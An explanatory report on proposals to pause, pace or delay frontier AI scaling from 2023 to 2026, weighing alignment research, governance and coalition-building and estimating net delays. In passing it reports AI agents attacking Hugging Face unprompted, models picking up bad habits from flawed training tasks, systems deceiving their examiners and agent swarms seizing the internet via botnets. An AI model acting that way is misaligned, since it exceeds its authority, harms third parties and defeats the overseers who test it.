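# Using a pause on AI scaling to build evaluations, governance and public support

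## What a pause on AI scaling is and what it has been proposed for

A pause on AI scaling is a temporary stop to some or all work on making the most capable AI systems more capable. Systems already released stay in use. Most people who call for a pause want companies, governments and researchers to use the time to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, set up regulators and laws, and build the public and political support that such laws need to pass and last. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies took up versions of it, though some would rather slow down than stop.

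### What there is to stop

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more computing power, more data and longer training. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training with more chips, for longer and on more text, has usually produced a more capable model. In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about a debate on pausing AI, Scott Alexander identifies two other sources of progress. People find better ways to train AI, and the same budget buys more powerful hardware over time. He thinks a six-month pause on the largest training runs would slow the first very slightly and the second not at all.

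Making a new model takes several stages, and a company can pause any of them. The first is pretraining, a long run over an enormous dataset that gives the model its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In late 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. In this stage, the model attempts practice tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A company might halt this stage alone if it finds the tasks faulty, since a model can learn bad habits from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blamed some of the company's security incidents partly on broken training environments that its filters had missed, according to *El CEO de Anthropic escribió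 lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026).

A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, some of them for the next model, so stopping internal use slows development. Stopping only the public release may not, because the company can still use the model to build a better one. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model among the most capable in existence) and paused the general release of others, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

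The remaining option is to limit chips and data centres. The people in Alexander's debate expected governments to enforce a ban on training by monitoring high-performance chips at home and banning their export to countries outside the agreement. But a limit on hardware also slows AI development by itself, and it is the only measure here that keeps computing power from accumulating while training is paused.

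### Pausing, pacing, waiting and banning

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

A waiting period is a narrower measure that bars a company, for a fixed time, from using a new, more capable model to build that model's successors. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at about 60 to 90 days and lets the responsible agency extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, during which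 it may still use the new model for security and safety research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the effect is smaller than it sounds because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), described a more drastic arrangement in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else could. Howard meant this as a challenge to companies that claim to want a slowdown, though he does not want one himself.

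An indefinite ban has no end date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that about 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A pause can also become a ban without anyone planning it. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent.

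People who agree that the danger is great disagree about whether to slow AI scaling or stop it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's 14 days would slow the car to 85, and that the driver should stop.

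Any of these measures can bind one company, several companies, or everyone under a law. A company acting alone needs nobody's agreement, but outsiders then have trouble telling whether it has stopped. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its delayed work, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Promises of future pauses also depend on the company's own judgement. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says that Anthropic pledged in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but loosened the pledge in 2026 so that it would no longer pause if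 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A joint pause eases companies' fear of falling behind, provided that they can check on one another and the law lets them agree. Infobae reports that Amodei thinks rivals in the United States would need an antitrust exemption from the government before they could agree on common limits. A statute binds companies that would rather not join, but its reach abroad is limited. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this ambiguous in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because the objection seems to concern a pause by America or by Anthropic alone. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

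### The six months of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *Open Letters* page. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

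They were specific about the use of the time. Laboratories and independent experts would together write and adopt shared safety protocols, under rigorous audit and oversight by outside experts. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Research would turn towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers to speed up the building of AI governance, for which the signatories set out a minimum:

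- new and capable regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and help trace leaked models
- a strong ecosystem of auditors and certifiers
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions with the resources to cope with economic and political disruption

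Much of this list needs legislation or public money. The laboratories could have written safety protocols themselves, but they could not have founded a regulator or changed liability law. A pause by companies would therefore have given legislators time without obliging them to use it. The Future of Life Institute did not expect to finish the work in six months, and wrote in its companion paper, *Policymaking In The Pause*, that it would "extend far beyond any pause". The laboratories kept training models, and companies and governments took up parts of the list without a pause.

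### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted the debate that Alexander wrote up. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. Alexander sorted their positions into five, ranging from a total stop to no pause at all. The three in between are different kinds of pause, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by what would end each one.

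A simple pause ends on a set date. The letter asked for one of six months, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed. Alexander writes that most people expected companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not burden them or delay anything. He adds that it could do harm in two ways. First, hardware would keep improving while training stood still, creating an overhang of unused chips, data and ideas. Every company would rush to use these when the pause ended, so AI would advance in one sudden jump instead of half a year of gradual steps. Second, companies that obeyed the pause would lose ground to those that did not, and the ones that obeyed would probably be the more careful ones. He also sees one real benefit, which is more time to learn how to control AI and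 to prepare for it socially and politically, but a simple pause does little to secure this because it includes no plan.

Supporters of a surgical pause want to stop scaling just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers who study how to control AI learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. The pause would last almost as long as the pausing side's lead. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, Alexander says, the right length would be 1.9999 years. A single leading laboratory could in principle do this alone, by using its lead to work on safety. But people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

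A regulatory pause could last only until a regulator exists. David Manheim, another participant, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine new frontier models for signs of danger. Of the three kinds of pause, this one ties time most closely to preparation. Alexander expects such a regulator to be overcautious, citing nuclear power, medicines and housing in San Francisco, but allows that someone who fears catastrophe might accept that. A stronger objection is that regulation fails if an advanced system can deceive its examiners or is dangerous even inside the test environment. Anyone who expects that has reason to prefer a total stop.

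Under this scheme, the 2023 letter proposed a simple pause with the aims of a regulatory one. It set a minimum length and listed tasks, but the pause could end whether or not the tasks were finished.

### The proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued in a post, "When AI Builds Itself", that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The purpose was "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Governments and developers would decide collectively, probably with laboratories checking on one another. Anthropic conceded that checking would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

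The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, followed on 9 July with Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a proposal for safe AI through international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

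Later that month Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body. Developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged. Semafor reports that he complained that people are not giving themselves the time and space to get AI right. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories also signed a letter that month on the need for an option to buy time (quoted in Reece, 2026).

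In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company nobody had told them to target. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The slowdown is meant to allow time for aligning and safeguarding models and, more generally, for public deliberation.

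On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that a pause was infeasible and undesirable and set out five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and pacing. Mynavi News reports that the principles on testing and pacing would let the authorities halt a model's training as well as its release. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence might become.

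These proposals repeatedly mention alignment and safety but are vaguer about institutions. "Societal structures" could mean almost anything, and only Hassabis and the second Amodei essay describe a body or an authority with specific tasks.

### The work in question

Three terms cover most of what people hope to build during a pause. Governance capacity is the set of legal powers, trained staff, access, information and sanctions that let a public body oversee AI developers. The standards body that Hassabis wants would have access, because it would receive models 30 days before launch, but it would also need staff who can examine a model in that time and some power to delay the launch if they object to what they find. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the speed of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.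 If that comparison is even roughly right, institutions will not build this capacity in the month before a launch.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. In Alexander's account, for example, a regulator asks a model to spread copies of itself and sees whether it can. Rules depend on such tests. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) that any standard for whether a system is safe to deploy requires tools for finding out what the system can do and where it goes wrong.

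A coalition is a set of companies, governments, organisations and voters whose joint support a rule needs to pass and to hold. For Amodei's common limits on progress, it would have to include the rival companies and, because of antitrust law, the American government. A letter can have many signatories without having a coalition behind it. Alexander judged that nobody really supported the compromise in the 2023 letter, and that people signed to express support for one or another of the positions it lay between.

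Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because, he says, it always faced the question "what would you do with the extra time?" His own answer in 2026 is mostly alignment research, while the 2023 signatories had also named audits, regulators and liability. If there were a pause, should the time be used to build evaluations, governance capacity and coalitions, and would the people responsible do the work?

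## Whether the time should go to alignment research, governance or public debate

Amodei thinks nobody in 2023 could have made good use of six extra months, because that year's models gave researchers too little to study. The models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026. He believes that if slowing down gained companies a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. He is in a hurry partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a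 network of hijacked computers. He also wants time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use the technology.

Amodei nevertheless rejects a pause. In November he gave two reasons besides his worry about authoritarian states: AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position depends largely on this belief about safety. Someone who expects a year or two of research to be enough can get that research done by slowing down, and has little reason to ask for a full stop.

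The AI Futures Project does not expect a year or two to be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so most of the time would have to come from an agreement. Lifland's plan therefore needs more time than Amodei's, and it would begin with negotiations, whereas Amodei would start by putting researchers to work on current models.

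In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, distinguishes three abilities that people need to build advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it. Alignment research contributes to safety progress, evaluations to risk evaluation, and laws, inspectors and treaties mostly to capability restraint. Public debate isn't a separate category, though governments will find it hard to restrain a large industry without public support.

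Carlsmith thinks there is a strong case for at least having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". Alignment research during a pause uses that option, while governance work can improve the ability to stop again, which matters if one pause will not be enough.

### Four premises

The case for spending a pause on preparation depends on four claims:

1. Institutions are shorter of calendar time than of money.
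2. The people concerned would not do the work as well without a pause.
3. They would do it during one.
4. The gain is worth more than the delayed benefits and the lost lead.

These can hold for one kind of work and fail for another, so it helps to take them separately.

#### Time and money

Regulators can use money to hire inspectors and buy them computers, but money can do little to speed up the passage of a law, and it cannot give regulators experience of cases that have not come up yet. Amodei points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A single parliament could have sat for that whole period.

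Some technical work is slow too. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, wrote that information security good enough to protect dangerous models could take years to build, and that nobody could put a date on the breakthroughs that alignment science needed. Even decades might not be enough. (He declared an interest: he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

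Slow institutions are a reason to pause only if the pause is long enough for them to do the task. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post, records a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause. In antra's opinion, the United States has almost no culture of seeking consensus or of organised expert debate, and would need at least a generation to develop one. If that is right, a pause of a year or two, or even five, will not produce good regulation.

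Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that the length of a pause matters less for alignment research than who manages it. He expects AI systems to do most of the safety research in a late pause. The speed of that research would then depend on how capable a model the managers dare to use and on how well people understand the findings. He imagines three models that speed up work 10, 20 and 40 times, with yearly risks of existential catastrophe of 0.2%, 1% and 5% respectively. He argues that choosing well among them, reading ambiguous evidence correctly and improving the models without making them less safe could together change the rate of progress by more than a factor of ten, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense diplomacy. Kwa would rather have one year under Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher he trusts, than three under the average head of an AI laboratory.

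His figures are guesses, and he concedes that he would be wrong if people had to do the safety research themselves because they could not check an AI's results. Others in the same discussion think alignment will probably fail whatever the managers do. For them, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because everyone stays alive for longer. Carlsmith also expects AI to do much of the alignment work, but he points out that the amount of time the AI has still matters.

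If Kwa is right, though, the first premise is much stronger for governance than for alignment. AI can help officials draft a bill, but it cannot hold an election or give a treaty partner several years to show that it keeps its word.

#### Whether the work needs a pause

Alignment researchers propose a fix, try it on a model, see what goes wrong and try again. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would break this loop by confining researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran the occasional toy experiment. She thinks this achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which speculation would become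 orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it. She added that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so it might be impossible for alignment to flourish while governments hold back capabilities.

The comparison with the years before 2020 was already imperfect, since researchers in a pause would keep the models they had, and it is weaker now. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was, which would mean there was little more to learn from it. That would be hard to say of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Amodei more or less agrees with her about 2023, but he argues that the facts have changed enough to justify slowing down in 2026.

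The rest of her argument depends on a question raised by a commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, who asks whether alignment techniques that work on one model keep working on the next, more capable one. If they do, a pause helps, because researchers can experiment for longer below a fixed ceiling without having to ship a product. If they do not, he thinks the outlook is terrible with or without a pause. He asks whether researchers who had only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have found techniques that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and says he does not know. It would strongly support Amodei's plan if they could have, and count heavily against it if they could not.

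Most of this does not apply to governance. A legislature can decide who is liable for harm without a stronger model, and an auditor can practise on today's data centres. Evaluations are partly affected, because a test for a dangerous ability is hard to check until some model comes close to having it. But Belrose also made political predictions that do apply to governance. She expected officials to slow safety research by requiring their approval for it, companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, and the question of when to lift the pause to become a culture war. She supports the first prediction with a comparison to American drug regulation. The others are plausible but have little evidence behind them.

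A more awkward objection to using a pause for governance is that governance work can start without one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists many preparations that companies and governments could begin at once. They could choose auditors in advance and settle what access the auditors get, share more information about safety incidents and computing power, and develop hardware for checking compliance.

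With a pause, rules and tests would still go out of date more slowly, and new institutions would have a better chance of being ready before dangerous models arrive. But a pause might also do harm. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and a successful pause would postpone some of that transformation, along with some of the pressure on legislators to act. On balance, the second premise seems true of finishing governance work in time, but not of starting it.

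#### Whether people would do the work

A company that pauses scaling can reassign the engineers and chips this frees up. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". Companies therefore do some of the work, but it is harder to tell from outside whether they do the most important part.

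The simplest pause the AI Futures Project can think of would require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, meaning running finished models for paying users. Auditors could check this fairly easily, and the companies would keep earning money. But any computing power that customers didn't use would have to stand idle, leaving none for alignment experiments. The project would like to reserve some for safety research, but admits that this complicates the pause because safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. The pause that is easiest to enforce is therefore the worst one for Amodei's purpose, though it would not hinder governance work in the same way, because that work needs very few chips.

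The project proposes its remedy for a later stage, with looser restrictions. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety work would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research. Publication also has a drawback, because companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid leaking them. Still, the project offers a mechanism for making the third premise true, which most proposals lack.

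Nobody has anything comparable for governance or public debate. Stopping a training run doesn't free up legislators, and companies can't reassign their engineers to public deliberation. The person who wrote up the conversation with antra compares wanting a pause to wanting time alone in a fast-moving relationship to work out where it is going. That is a fair account of what many people hope for, but nobody is responsible for this kind of reflection, and a pause could easily pass without it.

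#### What a pause costs

One drawback of a pause is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, a year's delay would mean that some people die of diseases that could have been cured.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly 4 to 8 months in raw capability, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is because much of China's progress comes from copying the abilities of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A pause might even protect the lead if companies used it to secure their models against theft.

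Whether a pause is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. As an illustration, the project supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a strict American regime could cut this to around 40% while staying ahead of China. At those odds, the harm from almost any delay is small by comparison. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if development continued roughly on its 2023 course. Even his lower figure would justify considerable delay, provided that the delay reduced the risk. Someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent will see a year without new medicines as the larger loss, however well the pause is planned.

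The proviso matters because a badly made pause could increase the risk. If everyone had shared his views, Karnofsky would have wanted the world in 2023 to stop general improvements to AI capabilities, the building of more hardware for large training runs, and algorithmic innovations that could contribute significantly to those improvements. The pause would have ended when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another might have followed soon after. He expected campaigners to get only what he called a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not hardware or algorithms, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. Rules with enough loopholes would work as an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI withdrew and the least worried raced ahead.

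He did not think every partial pause was bad. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best models of the time, provided the public broadly supported it and the implicit plan was to wait for a convincing way to limit the risks. He held this view even if enforcement was weak and no other country took part, because the law would send a strong signal abroad and he hoped that enforcement and protective measures would follow. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement. But the two examples differ mainly in political support and durability, which suggests that the fourth premise depends more on governance than on the length of the pause.

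Carlsmith adds that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that a poorly executed attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Others, including Barnett (2023) in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, fear that a pause would never end. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors stopped developing. The AI Futures Project lets companies keep that revenue to make a pause less costly to them. Both points are correct, and a government that wanted the companies' cooperation would probably have to accept the suspicion that the pause serves their interests.

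### Whether a pause rewards those who break it

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a conversation that took place after the Hugging Face attack. Its author advocated a pause before the conversation and was less keen on one afterward. Antra's main claim is that doing the science during a pause is a "pipe dream", for reasons that have little to do with science.

The gains from defecting during a pause would be extremely large. A country could use a hidden AI system every day, whereas a hidden nuclear weapon is of little use because a deterrent works only if others know about it. A pause would also give outsiders more reason to look for cheaper ways to train AI. Few investors back them now because they expect the leading laboratories to get there first, but the outsiders would have a chance if those laboratories stopped. Antra doubts that any government could regulate the training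 of new AI systems for more than three or four years without someone defecting, and adds that a pause could lead AI systems to treat people as adversaries. Antra's optimistic guess is that an incident would have an even chance of producing good legislation, and antra asks who would take that bet when bad legislation could permanently damage alignment.

Several readers disagreed. One replied that nobody can hide a data centre that draws several gigawatts. Another guessed that governments could track about a hundred times as much computing power as they would miss. A third said that the realistic alternative to a planned pause is populist rage, since the public will not leave the matter to the market. Another objection was to antra's habit of multiplying the ways a plan can fail. A world serious enough to agree on a pause would probably be serious about enforcing it too, so success at one step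 would tend to make success at the next more likely.

Nobody in this exchange has data, and their arguments about concealment are partly about different things. The reply about gigawatts concerns training the largest models by today's methods, while Antra means the search for better methods, which would take billions of dollars but only "many megawatts". Carlsmith, who is much friendlier to restraint, also worries that algorithmic research is hard to monitor and that, as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control can do more. One of the readers accepts that monitoring would have to expand over time to keep up.

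So there is good reason to think that a pause gets harder to hold over time, but no reason to think it would fail immediately. If the limit is about three years, Amodei's year or two fits within it, but Lifland's many years do not unless governments use the early part to build much better monitoring. Even someone who cares only about alignment therefore has a reason to put governance first in a long pause. Governance also matters for what happens after the pause. Antra asks how a laboratory's findings would become rules that others have to follow, and none of the replies answers this well.

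### Which has to come first

A pause that involves several parties needs a legal basis, ways to check who is complying, and enough political support to last, but these are the same things people hope to build during the pause. How serious this circular problem is depends on who is pausing.

A single company can stop tomorrow. Several companies agreeing to pause would first have to deal with the antitrust problem that *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order its own companies to pause with essentially no further preparation. If the penalties were harsh enough, whistleblower interviews and laws protecting whistleblowers might be enough for verification, though auditors inside the companies would be better. An agreement with China is much harder to improvise. Without preparation, each country might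 have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time so that the other could be sure it had paused. If engineers had already modified the chips so that they could run models but not train them, the two countries could start sooner and at much lower cost.

One answer is to prepare first. Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. He thought people could accept a conditional pause even if they considered the risks remote, manageable, or less important than competition with China. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree on the need to prepare for such a pause. He also thought regulation would have to follow and should be stricter than the companies' own promises. The antra post proposes drafting laws in advance for several likely kinds of incident, which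 takes few resources and offends few people.

Those who pledge a conditional pause can weaken or abandon the pledge before it is needed. Anthropic made such a pledge in 2023 and loosened it in 2026. The AI Futures Project sees the same danger in waiting for a milestone such as the full automation of coding. A government may change its mind in the meantime, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before the government agrees that it has reached the first one.

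Lifland proposes pausing first and negotiating afterwards. Karnofsky's hope that a moratorium would itself be a signal lends this some support, as does Carlsmith's distinction between "red-lighting" (halting further progress) and "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe). Green-lighting is harder to design, because countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge each other's systems. Countries could therefore agree to halt now and settle the rest later. Carlsmith warns, though, that unless the halt is fully effective everywhere, questions about how to do safety research and when to resume will become urgent fairly soon. A country that had paused first would then be designing its institutions in a hurry while its lead shrank, which is roughly the situation the pause was meant to prevent.

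A third possibility is to use short or mild pauses to build the capacity for longer ones. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but all would start trials of moderate pacing immediately, so that institutions can learn how to pace AI development. They would begin by reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research, partly because the publication rules need working out in practice. An early trial also sets a precedent. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice, although it would delay AI by only a few weeks.

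For most governance work, this third answer looks best, combined with whatever drafting and engineering can start without a pause. Pausing first makes more sense for someone who thinks dangerous systems are very close, since there would be no time for trials. The project's own plan is roughly similar, with a full halt as a stopgap that the project might skip if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

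Trials have limits, however. Karnofsky worried that a pause followed by nothing bad could make its advocates look as if they had raised a false alarm, and a series of short pauses repeats that risk. A company that observes its own waiting period learns how to run its research with an older model, but very little about how to inspect a rival that may be cheating, which is the skill an agreement with China would need most.

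## Estimating how much time a pause gains

A six-month pause rarely delays AI by six months. Some work usually continues during it, and companies make up part of the lost ground once it ends. Anyone planning to use the time needs to know the net delay, meaning how much later a given capability arrives because of the pause. A simple formula, made up here for illustration and not taken from any published model, separates the things it depends on:

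net delay = length of the pause × share of progress stopped × (1 − share recovered afterwards)

Suppose a six-month pause stops 80% of progress, and companies later recover half of what they lost. The net delay is 6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 months. Both shares must be between zero and one, so a single pause can never gain more time than its own length.

### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

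The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In December 2026, Lifland used it to estimate the effect of the measures Amodei had just proposed or adopted. He gave results for two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The first matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second could do nearly all white-collar work.

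| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
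| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are the middles of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. For the 60–90-day estimates, he also makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei proposes applying the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements without having to wait.

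In the first row, a six-week pause produces a delay of only 2–3 days, or about 5–7% of the pause's length. In the formula, that could happen if postponing the run stopped 20% of progress and the company later recovered 70% of the loss (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Other combinations give the same result, and Lifland does not split the figure this way. But the pause he modelled lets research and development continue, so staff can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and preparing a better run for when the pause ends.

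Amodei believes the postponement loses more time than that. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he called six weeks a lot of time because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added in a footnote that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. He and Lifland may be talking about different things. Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its competitors, and it could lose several weeks of sales if a model is late. Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on much more than one training run. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true figure were five times as large, it would be about two weeks, less than half of the pause.

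### Why a repeated wait can gain more than its length

The formula does not work for a waiting period, because a company has to wait again with every new model. Suppose each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the one before it. During a 14-day wait they have to use the older model, so they do only as much work as they could have done in seven days with the new one. The next model then arrives seven days late. If this happens four times before a milestone, the milestone arrives 28 days late, which is longer than any single wait.

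In general, the delay from each model is the length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*), where *s* is how many times faster researchers work with the new model than with the old one. The wait gains almost nothing if AI barely helps with research, because *s* is then close to one, but it gains nearly its full length if each model speeds up research tenfold. This formula is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it helps explain the pattern in the table. A waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by roughly the length of the wait. The delay grows beyond that only on the way to the second milestone, when AI does most of the research and using a less capable model slows progress more.

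The AI Futures Project lists this among the attractions of such a rule. The rule has the largest effect if AI speeds up its own development quickly, which is also when the danger is greatest. People who doubt that AI will do this can accept the rule too, since they would expect it to be very little burden. The project's best guess at a good rule is much stricter than Amodei's. It would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model's training had finished at least nine months earlier.

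### Overhang

The last term in the formula, the share of progress recovered afterwards, depends on the overhang of chips, data and ideas that builds up during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a limit on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can more or less catch up with where it would have been.

Whoever designs a pause has some control over the first condition. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers adjustable measures, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax whose rate can change. Neither has to end all at once, with every company suddenly free to start its largest training run. But these measures don't help much against evasion or a government that abandons the policy.

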